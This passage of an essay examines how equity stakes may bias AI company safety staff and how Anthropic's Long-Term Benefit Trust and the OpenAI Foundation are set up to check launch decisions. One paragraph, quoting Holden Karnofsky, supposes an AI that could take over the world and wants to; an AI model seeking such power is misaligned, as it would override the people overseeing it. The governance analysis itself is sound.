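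The most encouraging result concerns conflicts that people can avoid. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could accept or refuse an incentive that conflicted with their clients' interests. Those who would have to disclose the incentive were more likely to refuse it, so that they could declare no conflict.

Disclosure and cash pay would work better together. At present, an evaluator can only disclose that she holds equity, which her employer gives to nearly everyone. If companies offered evaluators cash of equal value instead of equity, and published how many of the people who approve launches still held shares, both the evaluators and the company would have a reason to reduce that number. Anthropic's prospectus revealed what its founders own, but the public can't see what its safety evaluators own.

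### Asking candidates about the money

Anthropic tries to influence who joins by asking candidates about its stock going to zero. The question leaves employees' financial stake in place but might keep out people who care about little else. Axios reports that an employee nominated for the task conducts the interview from suggested questions, not a fixed script. As a result, some candidates remember a question about the stock collapsing, while others remember a milder one about giving up revenue for safety. Two former employees said the interview did not originally include the question, and candidates' posts show that Anthropic was asking it in 2025.

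People are poor at predicting their own behaviour in such situations. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange showed this in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012). An experimenter asked 149 students to write a message persuading other students to join a study he had described as frightening and possibly harmful. They could refuse, and they could also report him anonymously to an ethics committee. About 77% wrote the message and 9% reported him. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, only 4% expected to comply and 65% expected to report him.

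Those students had no money at stake and nothing to gain by misleading anyone, whereas Anthropic's candidates want a job and are predicting how they will feel about a loss that may be years away. Even a candidate who sincerely says they would accept the loss calmly may be wrong.

The candidate who described on Blind how they had answered the question honestly thought the interviewer disliked their answer. If the candidate was right, the question may lead Anthropic to turn away people who notice that money matters to them and hire people who don't notice, or who say they don't.

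Candidates also have to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. This is probably the better question, because when Paul Taylor and Bruce Small pooled studies of job interviews in 2002, they found that questions about past behaviour predicted job performance somewhat better than hypothetical ones. However, few applicants have had to choose between their principles and several million dollars.

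Anthropic could check what staff said in their interviews against what they did later, such as whether they objected to a launch when it would have been easier to keep quiet.

### Deciding in advance when to leave

Employees can also write down what would make them resign before they have much to lose. This doesn't reduce their stake, but it lets them make part of the judgment while the stake is smaller. It helps more if they have less left to judge later. The conditions in this table are invented.

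| "I will resign if ..." | Who decides whether it has happened |
|---|---|
| "the company becomes reckless" | The employee, after years of vesting |
| "the company releases a model that its own report rates as more than a low risk" | The company, which writes the report |
| "METR says publicly that a launch was unsafe and the company doesn't withdraw the model within a month" | METR, if it has enough access to tell |

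Statements by insiders tend to resemble the first. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that if he were running an AI company, he would pause if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the AI only might be able to take over the world and might want to, he would ask his policy staff and people who knew other companies what a pause could achieve. He stressed that he was not speaking for Anthropic.

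This answer is sensible, and Karnofsky may be right that no single test result could settle the matter. But the uncertain case is by far the most likely, and in that case the decision would depend on a political forecast by people with shares in the company. A precise condition avoids relying on that forecast, but it could give the wrong result. For example, a company could lose a good safety researcher because of an evaluator's mistake. An employee could reduce that risk by promising to stop work and consult people outside the company for a month before resigning.

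People also have to be able to afford to keep the promise. Carlsmith says he will try to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares collapse. An engineer who takes out a large mortgage against unvested shares makes it much harder to act on her list of conditions. No frontier company is known to ask its staff for such a list. Anthropic's own experience is discouraging, since it dropped its written commitment to pause when keeping it might have become expensive.

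### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The remedies so far are meant to make insiders better judges. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given some power over each company to people who are supposed to have less to gain.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a body of five "financially disinterested" trustees who choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The company argued that ordinary directors answer only to shareholders, but that AI could harm people who have no contract with the company and no way to bargain with it.

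Since the listing, the trust has had the right to appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders' 50.1% of the shareholder votes lets them choose the other three. In principle, people with no financial interest choose a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, says the trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

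The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds, because one of its four seats has special rules. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, explains that if the trust names someone to that seat, or removes the person holding it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust therefore has undisputed control of only three seats, the same number as the founders. In a serious dispute, employees, whose own shares are at stake, would decide who gets the seventh.

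Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. The exemption allows a founder to help vet the directors the trust chooses, although the trust is meant to restrain the founders.

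Insiders could also abolish the trust. NPR reports that this takes the agreement of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could remove the trustees without their consent. The new terms protect the trust better against outside investors, who can't dissolve it while any founder objects, but less well against the founders, whose judgment it is supposed to check.

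Even with a friendly board, the trust is a slow way to stop a launch. The trustees would have to learn that a model was dangerous, then persuade or replace the directors they had appointed. The board would then have to overrule or dismiss Amodei. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas said in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that such decisions go to the board.

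*Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) relays two criticisms of the trust made to The Verge. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute expects little from it because it has no authority over day-to-day decisions, and a former employee doubted that it "has any meaningful power". Chaudhry's criticism is a little unfair, because Anthropic said from the start that the trust would deal with long-range questions. But releasing a very dangerous model could be an ordinary business decision and still be the most important one the company ever makes.

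Mowshowitz worries instead that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They are distinguished and don't need Anthropic's approval, but they will probably need someone else to tell them what a test result means.

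### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's arrangement gives outsiders more direct power but also a much larger financial interest. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public mission against profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, and Stokel-Walker reports that it can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

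| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it appoints | Four of seven, one subject to a possible staff vote | All of them |
| Power over a single launch | Only through the board | Its safety committee can halt it |
| Financial interest | Trustees are meant to have none | 26% of the company |

The foundation's stake was worth about $222 billion at the company's August 2026 valuation of $852 billion. A delay that cut the company's value by 2% would take $4.4 billion from the foundation's charitable work. Its directors don't own that money, but it could still bias their judgment, just as fines that went to his town could bias the Ohio mayor's.

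Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the business's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the business's board meetings without a vote.

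Sam Altman, or someone he designates, still makes the ordinary decisions about releases. Kolter's committee can intervene, but only if it knows there is a reason to.

### Can trustees overrule managers who know more?

OpenAI's independent directors owned no shares and had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but a letter from staff helped reverse their decision within days. An outside review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. Fortune (2026) reports that former directors testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them. If that is true, they had relied partly on what he chose to tell them when supervising him.

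The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described this difficulty in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). The person with the right to decide has formal authority. If that person knows too little to judge a proposal and approves whatever a better-informed subordinate recommends, the subordinate has real authority.

As a hypothetical example, suppose managers propose 100 launches and sincerely describe all of them as safe, but ten are dangerous. Unbiased trustees who hear only from managers can't tell which ones. They can either approve everything, including the ten dangerous launches, or block everything, including the 90 safe ones. Now suppose the trustees have their own evaluator, who correctly flags eight of the dangerous launches and wrongly flags nine of the safe ones. By blocking only the flagged launches, they prevent eight dangerous launches and needlessly delay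 nine safe ones. Without information, the trustees' independence is nearly useless.

Trustees therefore need their own technical staff, a budget that managers can't cut, and the right to question employees in private. The METR staff who already work inside Anthropic could report directly to the trust at little cost. The trustees could then also see confidential evidence that METR has to leave out of its public reports.

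Better information would also reduce the opposite danger, that trustees will interfere too much. Fried and Reiter (2026) note in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that people with no financial stake in a company also have no financial reason to make good decisions about it. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000 after agreeing to give it an independent board with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the dispute that followed, and in 2022 it gave the distributor what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, the opposite of what the board had wanted.

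Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where many of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left after Altman's return. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper. Two cases can't show how often such boards backfire. The employees' financial stake in OpenAI also hampered the board more than the directors' lack of one. With better evidence, the directors could have explained themselves to employees, but the employees would still have had shares they were waiting to sell.
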